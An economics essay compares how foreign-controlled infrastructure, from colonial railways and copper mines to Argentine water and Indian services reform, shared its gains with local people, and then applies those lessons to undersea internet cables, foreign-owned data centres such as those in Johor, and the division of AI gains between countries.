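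This was close to the bargain Vernon described, since the pipes could not be moved to France. But foreign ownership was not the only reason for the freeze, which applied to utilities generally. Letting water bills triple during a depression would also have been cruel and unpopular. Ferro, Castellano and Chaz Sardi (2020) describe successive Argentine policies that swung in opposite directions and failed, and blame in particular the use of utility tariffs to hold down inflation.

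*Water for Life* covers the 1990s, so it can't show whether the gains in child health survived the collapse. The pipes stayed in place, and families who had gained a connection kept it when the owner changed. The collapse did more harm to people still waiting for a connection. Ending the concession also left the country with a compensation bill, which should be counted as a cost of foreign ownership.

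### India opens its services to competition

In India, competition performed some of the functions that Argentina had left to regulators. State companies dominated telephones, banking, insurance and transport in the 1980s, and the telephone service was notoriously bad. A communications minister told parliament that anyone unhappy with it could return their telephone, since there was an eight-year waiting list. From the early 1990s the government gradually let in private companies, both Indian and foreign, and its limits on foreign ownership differed between industries.

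Arnold, Javorcik and colleagues (2010), in *Services Reform and Manufacturing Performance*, asked whether manufacturers became more productive as a result. They gave each of the four services a score for every year from 1991 to 2004. A score of 0 meant a state monopoly or something close to it, and 5 meant free entry and equal treatment of foreign companies, which no service reached. They then calculated how much the reforms should have mattered to each manufacturing industry:

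$$S_{jt} = \sum_k \alpha_{jk} R_{kt}$$

Here $R_{kt}$ is the score of service $k$ in year $t$, and $\alpha_{jk}$ is the share of its inputs that industry $j$ bought from service $k$ in 1993, before most of the reforms.

Suppose garment makers spend 4 percent of their input budget on telecoms and cement makers spend 1 percent. If the telecoms score rises from 0 to 3, the index rises by 0.12 for garments and 0.03 for cement. If productivity then grows faster among garment makers than among cement makers, the researchers credit the extra growth to the reform. The method can't detect a benefit that reached every industry equally.

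The study followed 3,771 large firms between 1993 and 2005. A rise of one standard deviation in the reform index, a typical difference between observations in the data, was associated with 11.7 percent higher productivity in Indian-owned firms and 13.2 percent higher productivity in foreign-owned ones. The separate estimates for Indian-owned firms were 6.5 percent for banking reform, 7.2 percent for telecoms and 19 percent for transport. These can't be added because a standard deviation is a different amount of reform in each sector. Insurance reform helped only foreign-owned firms.

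The services improved. The average time a container spent at a major port fell from 8 days in 1990 to 3.5 in 2005. Telephone faults fell by more than half, and urban waiting lists almost vanished. Manufacturers benefited as users of the services, whoever owned the banks and telephone companies.

Bas (2013), in *Does services liberalization affect manufacturing firms' export performance?*, found that the reforms also made manufacturers 6 to 8.5 percent more likely to export.

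The productivity estimates are weaker than they look. All the reform scores rise over time, so an industry that relied heavily on services and was growing quickly for other reasons would appear to have benefited from reform. When Arnold and colleagues allowed each industry its own trend, the gains from telecoms and transport appeared only in foreign-owned firms. A simpler before-and-after test produced a negative effect for transport. They also looked for gains in the years just before each main reform, when there should have been none, and found significant ones in 3 of 10 versions.

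Causation may also have run from manufacturing to services. *The Link Between Manufacturing Growth and Accelerated Services Growth in India* (2016) finds that manufacturing growth raised output, wages and productivity in services, especially in large urban firms. This doesn't explain why the government reformed one service before another, which Arnold and colleagues attribute mainly to politics within the services themselves. But it does make it harder to treat the improvement in services as independent of manufacturing.

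The study can't separate foreign entry from competition in general, because both raise the same score. Three of the same economists had found that in the Czech Republic, opening up services helped manufacturers mainly through foreign entry. The Indian evidence for this is less clear. Banking was the only service whose benefit to Indian-owned manufacturers remained when each industry had its own trend, and the government had capped foreign banks at 15 percent of total bank assets. Letting banks compete and set their own interest rates probably mattered more to these manufacturers than who owned the banks.

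## What separated local gains from extraction

Indian manufacturers gained from better banks and telephones whoever owned them. Foreign ownership alone explains little in the other cases too, because outsiders controlled nearly all of this infrastructure, yet local people gained a great deal from some of it and very little from the rest. The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence is that the infrastructure caused the local effects.

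| Case | Who controlled it | Built mainly for | Main users | Local income | Local capability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, India | British companies, then the colonial state | Troops and trade with Britain | Farmers, traders, passengers | Farm income up 16% | Slightly higher literacy, few senior posts | Strong on income, indirect on skills |
| Railways, Mexico | Companies reliant on foreign capital | Exports | Exporters, migrants | Freight savings worth 11.5% of GDP | Imported equipment | Moderate, division of gains unknown |
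| Railways, Ghana | Colonial state | Gold mines and the army | African cocoa farmers | Large gains that outlasted the trains | Farming skill, little industry | Strong locally |
| Railways, Kenya | Colonial state | A link to Uganda | European settlers, Asian traders | Towns by the line still ahead in 2009 | Unclear | Moderate |
| Railways, Nigeria | Colonial state | Farm exports | Northern groundnut farmers | Clear gains in the north, almost none in the south | More schooling in the north | Moderate |
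| Railways, Bosnia | Austria-Hungary | Troops, timber, imperial trade | Factories in and outside Bosnia | Unknown | Crafts declined on one line, brief factory growth elsewhere | Limited |
| Treaty ports, China | Foreign consuls, customs officers and firms | Foreign trade | Foreign and Chinese merchants | Cheaper loans up to 450 km away | More Chinese firms, close to the ports | Moderate |
| Railways and industry, Japan | Japanese state and companies | Japanese industry | Japanese firms and travellers | Fast growth in modern exports | Local engineers ran railways within 20 years | Good on timing, weak on cause |
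| Banana lands, Costa Rica | United Fruit | Banana exports | Company workers | Poverty about 12 points lower | More primary schooling, no more secondary | Strong near the border |
| Copper mines, Congo | Union Minière | Copper exports | Company workers and families | Wealthier and healthier today | Skilled workers, no African supervisors by 1958 | Moderate |
| Copper mines, Zambia | Rhokana | Copper exports | Mostly migrant workers | No clear gap at the boundary | No clear gap at the boundary | Moderate |
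| Electricity, Brazil | Canadian and American companies | Paying customers | Cities and factories | Low prices, then shortages | Grew under state companies | Weak |
| Water, Argentina | Private operators, some foreign | Paying customers | Households | Child deaths down 8% | Unknown | Fairly strong on health |
| Services, India | Indian and foreign firms | Paying customers | Manufacturers | Productivity up about 12% | Unclear | Moderate to weak |

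Most of these cases brought some local gain in income or living standards. Cheaper freight and cleaner water help whoever uses them, even if the owner built the infrastructure for other customers. Few cases were extractive from beginning to end. The closest were the rubber concessions of the Congo Free State, which left people poorer and less healthy than their neighbours, and the loss-making military railways that Bosnians paid for.

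Gains in capability were rarer. Only Japan learned to run its railways and then build its own locomotives within about forty years, and it controlled its railways itself. Incentives may explain part of the difference, since a foreign owner earns more when farmers ship more cocoa but loses bargaining power when it trains local engineers.

The cases suggest seven conditions that might separate the good outcomes from the bad. Fourteen cases are too few to test seven conditions properly, particularly since some of them tend to occur together. Cases that contradict a condition are therefore more informative than cases that support it.

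### Access and alternatives

Open access can spread the gains beyond the owner's workers. Any farmer near a station in Ghana could send cocoa by train, and Chinese merchants could trade in the treaty ports, so they gained without working for the owner. United Fruit's workers gained without open access, but families just outside its land could seldom use its schools. Open access does not always help, though. Distant factories could also use Bosnia's Banja Luka line, and their cheap goods seem to have driven craftsmen back to farming.

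Railways most helped people who had no other cheap way to move goods. Nigeria is the best test because the same colonial government built lines in both halves of the country. The lines brought lasting benefits in the north but almost none in the south, where boats already reached the ports. In *Colonial Persistence*, a review of research on the legacy of colonial rule, Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay (2025) cite southern Nigeria as an example of an investment with no lasting effects.

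Ghana and India fit this explanation too, but Bosnia does not, since it was mountainous and had hardly any track before the Habsburgs arrived. The amount people ship also matters. Railways cut freight prices far more in India than in the Cape Colony, but users gained about the same share of GDP in both because Indians shipped less.

The lack of an alternative also lets the owner charge almost as much as porters do and keep nearly all the saving. Ghana's colonial government did not do this, but a private company might have.

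### Schools, law and mobile workers

In Bosnia, work outside farming grew for longer where people had more education and the authorities enforced the law more strongly. Foreign courts seem to have made loans cheaper in China. In Japan, most boys were in school by 1890. But people in rural India and northern Nigeria gained from the railways even though few of them could read when the railways came. A farmer can sell more groundnuts without being able to read, but running a spinning mill takes literate clerks and mechanics. Schooling therefore probably matters more for capability than for income.

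The benefits of schooling may also last. Fenske and colleagues report that Indian districts where the colonial government spent more on primary education in 1911 tended to have higher literacy in the 1970s. This is only a correlation, and railways also led some families to keep their sons in school.

United Fruit and Union Minière spent heavily on their workers when they had trouble finding or keeping them. The Rhodesian copper mines had a steady supply of migrant workers and spent less. Labor scarcity can explain little about the local gains from ports or power lines, because most of the people who benefit from those do not work for the owner.

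The results were usually bad where workers could not leave. The review describes lasting harm from the *mita*, a forced labour system that Spain imposed on parts of Peru and Bolivia. Villages once subject to it later had worse roads and less education, and their households now consume less. Java is an exception, because its sugar factories attracted other industry.

### Prices and contracts

Competition and regulation mostly affect who keeps the savings from infrastructure. Competing British railways passed most of their gains on to users, and in a simulation of Argentina's economy, effective regulation mainly helped people with low incomes. But Brazil's price controls left foreign power companies with little reason to expand, and shortages followed.

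Competition among employers is not always better for workers. In Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten's model of Costa Rica, a sole employer left workers slightly better off than competing employers did. Users of India's railways gained a great deal even without an independent regulator, because carts and pack animals had been so expensive that the railways could charge a profitable rate and still leave most of the saving to users.

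Contract terms determine who bears the risk. Guarantees can help get a railway built, as in India and Japan, but they are expensive when traffic grows slowly, and the payments leave the country when the owners live abroad.

Contracts worked better when they set dates at which the state could buy the railways. India's colonial government used these clauses to take over the guaranteed railway companies, and running costs fell, whereas Brazil and Argentina had long disputes over the price of taking back their utilities. However, a buy-back clause benefits whoever governs at the time, which in India was the colonial government rather than Indians.

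### A channel for learning

Japan had the most deliberate plan for learning, with hired teachers, an engineering college and translated books, and it got the best results. It also had a capable state and mass schooling, so nobody can say how much the plan contributed to those results.

Merchants in China's treaty ports learned without any plan to teach them, but few of the companies they founded were far from a port. India's railways show that people don't learn enough by working beside foreigners who keep most of the senior posts. Union Minière trained Congolese workers to replace Europeans in many jobs, but not as supervisors. In each case, people learned little beyond what the jobs open to them required.

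### What comparisons within a country miss

Most of this evidence comes from comparing places inside one country, so it misses national costs and may count relocation as growth. Studies in Nigeria and China found no clear sign of losses just outside the areas that gained. But people can move much further, so a national total such as Ghana's cocoa exports is better evidence of a net gain.

A worse problem with national comparisons is that the estimated effect of colonial rule depends on what we assume would have happened without it. Fenske and colleagues illustrate this with India's GDP per person. If India would otherwise have followed China's path, British rule made only a modest difference to growth. If it would have followed the path of Thailand, which Europeans never colonised, the effect was negative. If it would have continued its own trend from before 1750, the effect was positive.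 Fenske and colleagues doubt that any comparison can settle the matter, so researchers ask narrower questions, such as how one railway affected one region.

Almost no study compares foreign and local ownership of the same infrastructure. Research on the takeovers of India's railways comes closest, but both the old and new owners answered to London. Okoye and colleagues found no consistent difference between Nigeria's colonial lines and the one it completed after independence, though the later line also ran through different places. Dries compared two foreign companies in the Copperbelt, and the Argentine water study compared private operators with public ones.

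Two other studies compare degrees of foreign rule, which is not quite the same as foreign control of infrastructure. From 1848 to 1856 Lord Dalhousie annexed Indian princely states whose rulers died without a natural heir. Whether a ruler died heirless in those years had little to do with how promising the state was, so Lakshmi Iyer used it as an instrumental variable for direct British rule. She found that areas under direct rule later had fewer schools, health centres and roads than areas where Indian princes ruled under British supervision. *The colonial legacy in India* (Iyer and Weir, 2025) used data from two decades later and found that these gaps had disappeared, which suggests that later governments can undo some of the effects of colonial rule.

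The other study in the review, by Feyrer and Sacerdote, points in the opposite direction. They used wind patterns to predict when Europeans colonised islands. Each additional century of colonial rule raised present-day GDP per person by roughly 40 to 70 percent. But GDP includes the profits of foreign owners, and a century of colonial rule brought many changes besides infrastructure. Neither study shows what would have happened if local people had owned the same railway.

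### Lasting effects and spatial noise

Many of the studies above compare places today according to what happened to them a century ago. Economists call this persistence research, and some doubt its statistics. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, generated pairs of unrelated random variables, each with similar values in nearby places. Ordinary tests often found a highly significant relationship between the two variables.

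Neighbouring towns are alike in many ways, so each additional town adds less information than an unrelated one would. Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later version of *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulated 250 towns with realistic similarity between neighbours. An average across these towns was about as precise as one from 12 unrelated towns. When they compared two unrelated variables without correcting for the similarity between neighbours, 38 percent of the results passed the usual significance test, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected.

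Some economists objected that Kelly had tested the simplest version of each published result, without the published controls for region and geography. Conley and Kelly therefore reran 30 well-known studies with their full sets of controls. They first removed broad geographical patterns, such as a gradual change from north to south. Then they divided the places into a few large blocks, usually four, and measured uncertainty by how much the blocks differed. Only 2 of the 30 results remained significant at the 5 percent level.

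None of the 30 is about railways, ports or utilities, but two bear on these cases. One is Iyer's work on direct rule. Conley and Kelly retested a result from it on fertiliser use and found that a gap as large as the one in the data would appear by chance about a third of the time even if direct rule had no effect. The other is Melissa Dell's study of the *mita*, which compares villages on either side of a boundary, much as the Costa Rican study does. Its result also lost statistical significance when retested.

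As Conley and Kelly emphasise, these results do not prove that the effects are absent. With only four blocks, an estimate has to be about 3.2 times its standard error to count as significant, compared with about 2 times in an ordinary large sample, so the test will miss some real effects.

Fenske and colleagues reply that the problem affects any research that uses data on places, and that economists already have ways to deal with it, such as controlling for location and allowing for similarity between neighbours when they calculate margins of error. But *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* (Müller and Watson, 2024) shows that these corrections can fail when the similarity is very strong, so that unrelated variables still appear related. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) has since presented software that tests for this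 problem and corrects it. Becker and Voth wrote or co-wrote three of the 30 studies that Conley and Kelly retested, so at least some persistence researchers take the criticism seriously.

An infrastructure finding is more credible if it passes a second test that a chance result would probably fail. The findings passed such tests in India (Donaldson's placebo lines), Argentina (deaths unrelated to water) and Costa Rica (false borders). The Chinese customs study is probably the weakest case because it rests on only 16 counties.

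Fenske and colleagues list other weaknesses of persistence research. Some studies link a historical cause to a modern outcome without examining the years in between, while better ones trace the effect through intermediate dates, as Jedwab and colleagues did in Kenya. Poor data are also common. One widely used map of colonial missions leaves out more than 90 percent of those in Ghana, which would matter to any study that used it to separate the effects of missions and railways.

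Casey and Klemp (2020), in *Historical Instruments and Contemporary Endogenous Regressors*, raise a different objection, which concerns the size of effects. In a famous 2001 study, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson used death rates among early European settlers as an instrumental variable for the quality of institutions, such as protection of property, in former colonies. Settler deaths would have influenced institutions centuries ago, but the study measured institutions in recent times. Casey and Klemp show that the method then gives

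$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\eta}{\delta}$$

where $\eta$ is the effect on today's income of improving institutions by one point in the past, and $\delta$ is how much of that point survives today.

Suppose an event improved a country's institutions by 10 points in 1800, only 4 of those points survive, and income is now 20 percent higher as a result. Each point gained in 1800 raised today's income by 2 percent, but the usual method divides the 20 percent by the 4 surviving points and gives 5 percent. When Casey and Klemp corrected for this, their estimate of the long-run effect of institutions was about a third of the usual one.

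Most of the railway studies avoid this problem because they measure the railway itself, and a district's distance from an old line does not change over time. The problem would arise if someone used old railways to estimate the effect of today's roads or schools.

### Predictions for new infrastructure

The cases suggest five predictions about infrastructure under external control, which researchers could check against any new project.

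1. Users will gain most where the new service replaces something expensive and they have a lot to send or buy. The prediction fails if places that already had cheap alternatives gain just as much. It has the most evidence behind it, mainly from Nigeria and Ghana.

2. If outsiders cannot use the infrastructure, the gains will go mostly to the owner's workers and suppliers. Researchers could compare firms and wages a few kilometres from the site with those in similar places further away. Large gains among nearby firms that neither use the service nor sell to the owner would count against it.

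3. When the owner's costs fall, prices will fall by a similar amount only if customers can switch to a rival or a regulator can make the owner pass on the saving. If the regulator pushes prices below the cost of adding capacity, waiting lists will grow. Company accounts and waiting times would show whether this happens.

4. Owners will spend more on housing, schools and training where they need many workers and have trouble keeping them. The best test would compare sites that belong to the same company but have different rates of staff turnover.

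5. Local people will hold few of the senior technical posts after twenty years unless the government or the contract set out at the start how they would get them. This rests mainly on Japan's success and on the slow progress in India and the Congo, so it is less certain than the first prediction. It is also easy to check, by counting who holds the posts.

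## Foreign-owned internet cables and data centres

Before about 2010, much of Africa reached the internet by satellite, which was slow and expensive. Undersea cables then landed along the coasts, and anyone in a connected town could buy faster access from a local provider. If the first prediction above is right, users should have gained a great deal.

Groups of telephone companies, some of them African, owned most of these cables, so foreign control was only partial. In several countries on the west coast, the national telephone company had a monopoly on the SAT-3 cable and kept prices high until rival cables arrived.

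### Internet cables and jobs in Africa

*The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), by Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen, measures how undersea internet cables affected jobs in 12 countries. The cables end at the coast, and a land network called the backbone carries their traffic inland. Hjort and Poulsen used difference-in-differences, comparing people living within about 500 metres of the backbone with people further away, before and after a cable landed. The share of people with a job rose by 3.1 percent in South Africa, and by 6.9 and 13.2 percent in two surveys that each covered several countries. Most of the new jobs were in skilled occupations, though people with little schooling gained too. There was little sign that connected areas had taken jobs from other places.

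These results are now in doubt. David Roodman reanalysed the data in a 2024 comment on the article and found that most of the effects did not hold under reasonable changes to the method. To protect people's privacy, one of the surveys shifts the recorded position of each neighbourhood at random, by up to 2 km in towns and 5 km in the countryside, so many people whom the study counted as connected may have lived outside the 500-metre zone. Hjort and Poulsen also reported that connected places became brighter at night, but the satellites that measure brightness changed at the end of 2009, just as the cables were arriving.

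Goldbeck and Lindlacher, in *Digital Infrastructure and Local Economic Development*, studied the slower connections that came first. A town could get online only when a cable had reached the country and the backbone had reached the town. They looked at mid-sized towns that got access incidentally, just as railway researchers study villages between two garrisons. Early internet access made these towns 10 percent brighter at night, they think mainly because more people had jobs. If brightness reflects output there as it does on United Fruit's former land, early access raised their output by about 3 percent.

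### Where the data-centre money goes

People can use a data centre from far away. A bank in Nairobi can rent computers in Frankfurt, and a country can gain from using AI without hosting any data centres. The gains from hosting one therefore come mostly from construction, wages, taxes and local purchases.

Foreign companies announced $322 billion of data-centre investment in 2025, nearly a quarter of the capital spending that firms planned abroad that year. The figure comes from *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026), published by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private investment. The paper's chart shows $146 billion for 2024. By that chart, announcements more than doubled, but the text gives the increase as 74 percent.

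North American firms accounted for $426 billion of the roughly $800 billion announced between 2016 and September 2025. Firms from East Asia and the Pacific announced $158 billion, Western European firms $118 billion and firms from the United Arab Emirates $75 billion. Western Europe was the largest destination, with $336 billion, while Africa received $33 billion, a quarter of it from African firms.

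Emerging markets get about 40 percent of the projects but a smaller share of the money. Malaysia, India and Brazil are the leading recipients. Microsoft has promised India $17.5 billion by 2029, and Chinese firms announced $41 billion for Brazil in 2025. China receives little foreign investment of this kind because its own technology and telephone companies build most of its data centres. All these figures are for announced projects, and Aykut and colleagues warn that companies may delay or abandon some of them.

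### Local effects in the United States

The best measurements of data centres' local effects come from the United States. Companies choose sites with cheap power and land, and good fibre-optic connections, so researchers face the same selection problem as with railways.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, used old railway corridors to get around this problem. Companies have often laid long-distance fibre along existing railway lines because crossing many separate properties is slow and expensive. A data centre also needs a point where it can connect to the fibre. The researchers scored each county on whether its terrain made a long-distance route cheap to build and whether it had access to the fibre network.

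They then multiplied these scores by the growth of large data centres outside the United States, which a single American county could hardly influence. Suppose one county scores 0.8 and another 0.2, and foreign data centres grow by 50 percent. The method predicts growth of 40 percent in the first county and 10 percent in the second, and the researchers check whether the first county's economy also grew faster.

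Counties with more predicted growth gained jobs, businesses and income. Construction jobs came early, and the gains in total employment lasted. House prices rose and public water systems withdrew more water. Electricity prices also rose, but later.

An earlier version of the paper gives estimates of the effects, though it used a different method to predict where data centres would go. When a county's total data-centre revenue grew by a factor of about 2.7, employment in 2020 was 3.9 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and electricity prices were 0.9 percent higher. When Alvarez and colleagues compared only counties in the same state, the employment gain fell to 2.6 percent, the effect on electricity prices fell almost to zero, and neither was statistically significant.

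That version relied partly on how many college-educated city dwellers a county had in 1980. Such places have done well for many reasons, so some of the estimated gains probably had nothing to do with data centres. The railway method is better in this respect, and it does not predict how counties fared before data centres spread. But flat corridors also suit motorways and warehouses, and online shopping grew at the same time as cloud computing, so some of the gains estimated this way may also have other causes.

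*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) compares counties before and after their first data centre opened with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9 percent in the first three years and by about 3.5 percent in the longer term, and wages eventually rose by 5 percent. Nearly all of these gains came from metropolitan counties, where jobs grew by 4.1 percent. The effects on jobs and wages were negligible in less populous counties.

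Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers*, an account of the same research, attributes the difference to the workers and suppliers available nearby. A data centre in a city can hire local electricians, engineers and equipment suppliers. A rural facility often employs fewer than 100 permanent staff and brings in specialists from elsewhere. Rural counties did see a small fall in unemployment, and they may also collect more tax.

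Other studies find smaller effects. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, which summarises work by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, compares places that got a data centre with places where a company announced one and then cancelled it. The cancelled projects serve the same purpose as placebo lines. Jobs in data processing rose by 56 percent over a decade, but from a small base. The typical county gained only 100 to 200 jobs, and wages did not change.

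The two studies' estimates differ widely. In a county with 100,000 workers, Yue and Zeng's 3.5 percent would be 3,500 jobs. Bahar and Wright's figures mostly reflect data processing and telecommunications, while Yue and Zeng count all jobs, including restaurant and construction work. But Bahar and Wright also found that counties with data centres had been growing faster before the centres arrived, so comparing them with ordinary counties is risky. Their own comparison uses only 52 cancelled projects.

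Texas has many data centres and gives them generous tax breaks. Hicks, Boyce and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, followed all 254 Texas counties from 2000 to 2024 and found a brief rise in construction work but negligible long-term job growth. They expect the tax breaks to cost $9 billion by 2030 and call them an inefficient way to create local jobs.

House prices can rise across a county but fall near a data centre. Schlauch and Greenhill (2026), in *Data Centers Lower Nearby Housing Values*, found that prices within 3 miles of a large data centre fell by an average of 3 percent over five years, and by 7.2 percent within 1 mile. Bahar and Wright found rises of 2 to 5 percent over a wider area. Homeowners elsewhere in the county may therefore gain at the expense of those near the site, while renters gain only if they want to live next to it.

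The evidence on electricity bills is even more mixed. Yue and Zeng found that prices rose by about 5 percent in places where a utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models Texas serving 371 announced projects by 2030. In one representative case, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, about two-thirds of it from higher wholesale prices. Allowing new gas plants near the data centres cuts the increase to 0.92 cents.

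On the other hand, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that doubling data-centre capacity lowers household electricity prices by 3.5 percent. One possible reason is that a large customer helps to pay for poles, wires and staff that the utility needs anyway. This can lower everyone's bills if the grid has power to spare, but if power is scarce, bidding for it raises them. A host country would therefore need to know whether its grid has spare power.

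### Why poorer hosts may gain less

American results probably overstate what a poorer country would gain, though this is an inference. Local firms in many poorer countries can't supply transformers or cooling systems, so the closest American comparison may be a rural county. American companies own most American data centres, so the profits stay in American GNI, but profits from data centres they own abroad would leave the host country. Weak grids also have less power to spare. Aykut and colleagues warn that rising demand could cause more frequent outages and make data centres, households and small businesses compete for reliable power.

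Local firms may gain if a nearby data centre lets them rent computing instead of buying their own. In *Data (Center) Economy*, Park and Bae (2025) used World Bank surveys of firms in developing countries and found higher sales, profits and output per worker where domestic data centres were available. The firms' costs were no lower, which is odd if cheaper computing was the main benefit. The results are correlations, and data-centre companies prefer growing markets, where firms would sell more anyway.

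Governments have tried to attract data centres by making it harder to send personal data abroad. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) sorted national data laws by strictness and tracked how many data centres opened after a country first adopted rules at least as strict as the European Union's. Countries with above-median GDP gained about 1.2 extra data centres a year, an increase of roughly 40 percent. The rules had no measurable effect in countries with smaller economies, and the estimate for all countries together was too imprecise to be useful.

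The laws had no effect on data centres that mine cryptocurrency, which served as a check because they handle no personal data. So the laws probably caused the increase, though richer countries might have tightened their rules just as their own markets took off.

In the model, a law that forces firms to use some local computing also raises their costs if local computing is more expensive than foreign computing, so they use less computing in total. A country can therefore gain a data centre at the expense of its other businesses. A small country may face the higher costs without getting a data centre, since companies may decide that its market is too small to justify building one.

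### A 100-megawatt data centre

Suppose a foreign company builds a 100-megawatt data centre in a developing country. I took its rough cost and staff numbers from published project figures and assumed the rest, so the result is an inference about AI, not a finding.

Aykut and colleagues list a planned campus in Mexico that would cost $4.8 billion for about 900 megawatts, or $533 million per 100 megawatts. This price presumably excludes the computers, because the developer, CloudHQ, leases space to other companies. The best guide on their list to a price that includes computers is a project in Argentina of up to 500 megawatts and up to $25 billion, or $5 billion per 100 megawatts. These prices are rough. Google's planned centre in India works out at $1.5 billion per 100 megawatts, and the Argentine figure may include some of the power supply.

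Of the $5 billion, about $4,467 million buys imported computers. Alvarez and colleagues cite an industry estimate that electrical and mechanical systems make up 53 percent of construction costs. If the host imports those too, another $283 million goes abroad. Only the remaining $250 million, which pays for local building work, adds to the host's GDP while the site is being built. At the Mexican rate, the site would employ about 800 people during construction and 100 afterwards.

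Once open, the centre earns $1,250 million a year in this example. It pays its 100 staff an average of $40,000 and spends $16 million on local services such as security. It runs at 80 percent of full power and uses about 700 million kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $70 million at 10 cents each. Half of that pays for imported fuel. The computers wear out in five years and the building and its equipment in 20, which costs the owner $920 million a year. That leaves a profit of $240 million, which the host taxes at 24 percent.

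| Yearly item ($ million) | Amount | Adds to GDP | Adds to GNI | Reaches local people, firms or the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Local services | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Electricity | 70 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Wear on building and computers | 920 | 920 | 920 | 0 |
| Tax | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Profit sent abroad | 182 | 182 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,250 | 1,215 | 1,033 | 113 |

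GDP rises by $1,215 million and GNI by $1,033 million, but only $113 million reaches anyone in the host country, so comparing GDP with GNI misses most of the gap between GDP and what the host receives. National accounts subtract foreign owners' profits from GNI after deducting depreciation. The money set aside to replace worn-out chips therefore stays in the host's GNI, even though it belongs to the foreign owner and will go to a foreign chipmaker. Ireland has the same problem with foreign-owned patents and aircraft, which is one reason it publishes GNI*.

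Even $113 million may be too high, because that figure holds only if the staff and suppliers would otherwise have had no work and the power station would otherwise have stood idle. If the data centre takes electricity from factories, the host country gains nothing from the electricity sales. The owner could also record most of the profit in another country by having the local company charge its parent a low price, and the host country would then lose much of the tax.

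In this example, tax makes up about half of the local gain and wages under 4 percent. The owner has few workers to retain, so it has much less incentive than United Fruit had to spend on them. The terms a host negotiates on tax and electricity therefore probably matter far more than the number of jobs.

### Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has become one of the largest data-centre sites in Southeast Asia. Singapore, which is short of land and power, paused approvals for new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and developers built in Johor instead. By mid-2025 Johor had approved more than 40 projects worth over $40 billion.

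The example uses Malaysia's normal company tax rate of 24 percent. But a national scheme introduced under the 2022 budget offers companies that build digital infrastructure an investment tax allowance, which lets them deduct up to 100 percent of their capital spending from taxable income, on top of the usual deduction for wear. The data centre in the example would have $5 billion to deduct and $240 million of profit a year, so it would pay no tax for at least a decade. Local income would fall from $113 million a year to $55 million.

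State officials expected several thousand jobs from the approved projects. Companies' forecasts for Malaysia as a whole are hard to compare. According to Aykut and colleagues, Google linked a $2 billion investment to about 26,500 jobs by 2030, while Amazon expected its $6.2 billion investment to support about 3,500 jobs a year until 2038. Google's figure is more than 20 times as high per dollar.

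Forecasts like these depend heavily on which jobs a company counts. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes the usual method, which counts jobs at the site, jobs at suppliers, and jobs that depend on those workers' spending. The last two are estimated with multipliers, so the total can be many times the number of people who work at the data centre. Hicks and colleagues found that such models often predict far more jobs than appeared in Texas.

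Water has caused the most friction, because data centres use it for cooling and Johor has had to worry about supplies for its own residents. In 2024 the state set up a committee to vet applications, and it rejected almost 30 percent of them in its first months. In late 2025 officials said they would stop approving the types of data centre that use the most water.

Electricity is the other worry. In July 2025 Malaysia introduced new electricity tariffs that raised costs for data centres by more than 10 percent, according to analysts. Malaysia still gets most of its power from coal and gas, and Aykut and colleagues cite a projection that emissions from its data centres will grow severalfold by 2030.

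Johor has become choosier now that companies have invested there, as Vernon's obsolescing bargain would predict. But we can infer that its bargaining power over them is probably weaker than Brazil's was over its power companies. In the example, computers account for almost 90 percent of the investment, and the owner has to replace them every five years. If Malaysia raised taxes or tariffs too far, the owner could ship the newest machines elsewhere or let the old ones wear out without replacing them.

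## How gains from AI may divide between countries

Malaysia can tax the data centres in Johor, but hosting computers is only one way to earn money from AI. Others are making chips, training models and writing applications that use them. These businesses have different owners, so a country may do well from one and have no part in the rest. Users also gain when AI is worth more to them than it costs.

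### Who owns each layer

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced chips that AI runs on, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 percent. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

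A host country may gain more than in the example of a 100-megawatt data centre, which took in $1,250 million a year and left $113 million in the country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new centre of this size takes in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, or about $2,400 million a year. If costs stayed the same, the owner's tax bill would rise from $58 million to $334 million, and the local gain would rise to $389 million. The higher revenue probably lasts only while the chips are new. But a tax break like Malaysia's would cancel the tax in those same years, so it could cost the host far more than the example suggested.

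Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest models available to the public. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on suitable hardware.

The application layer is the easiest to enter. Suppose a Kenyan company sells clinics a booking assistant for $10,000 a year and pays $4,000 of that to a foreign company to use its model. The other $6,000 stays in Kenya as wages and profit. If the clinics buy the assistant from an American software company instead, all $10,000 goes abroad.

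The US government wants American firms to sell the layers together. In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce invited groups of companies to propose packages for its American AI Exports Program. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. In November the department chose the first 33 groups. It now calls the program the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence".

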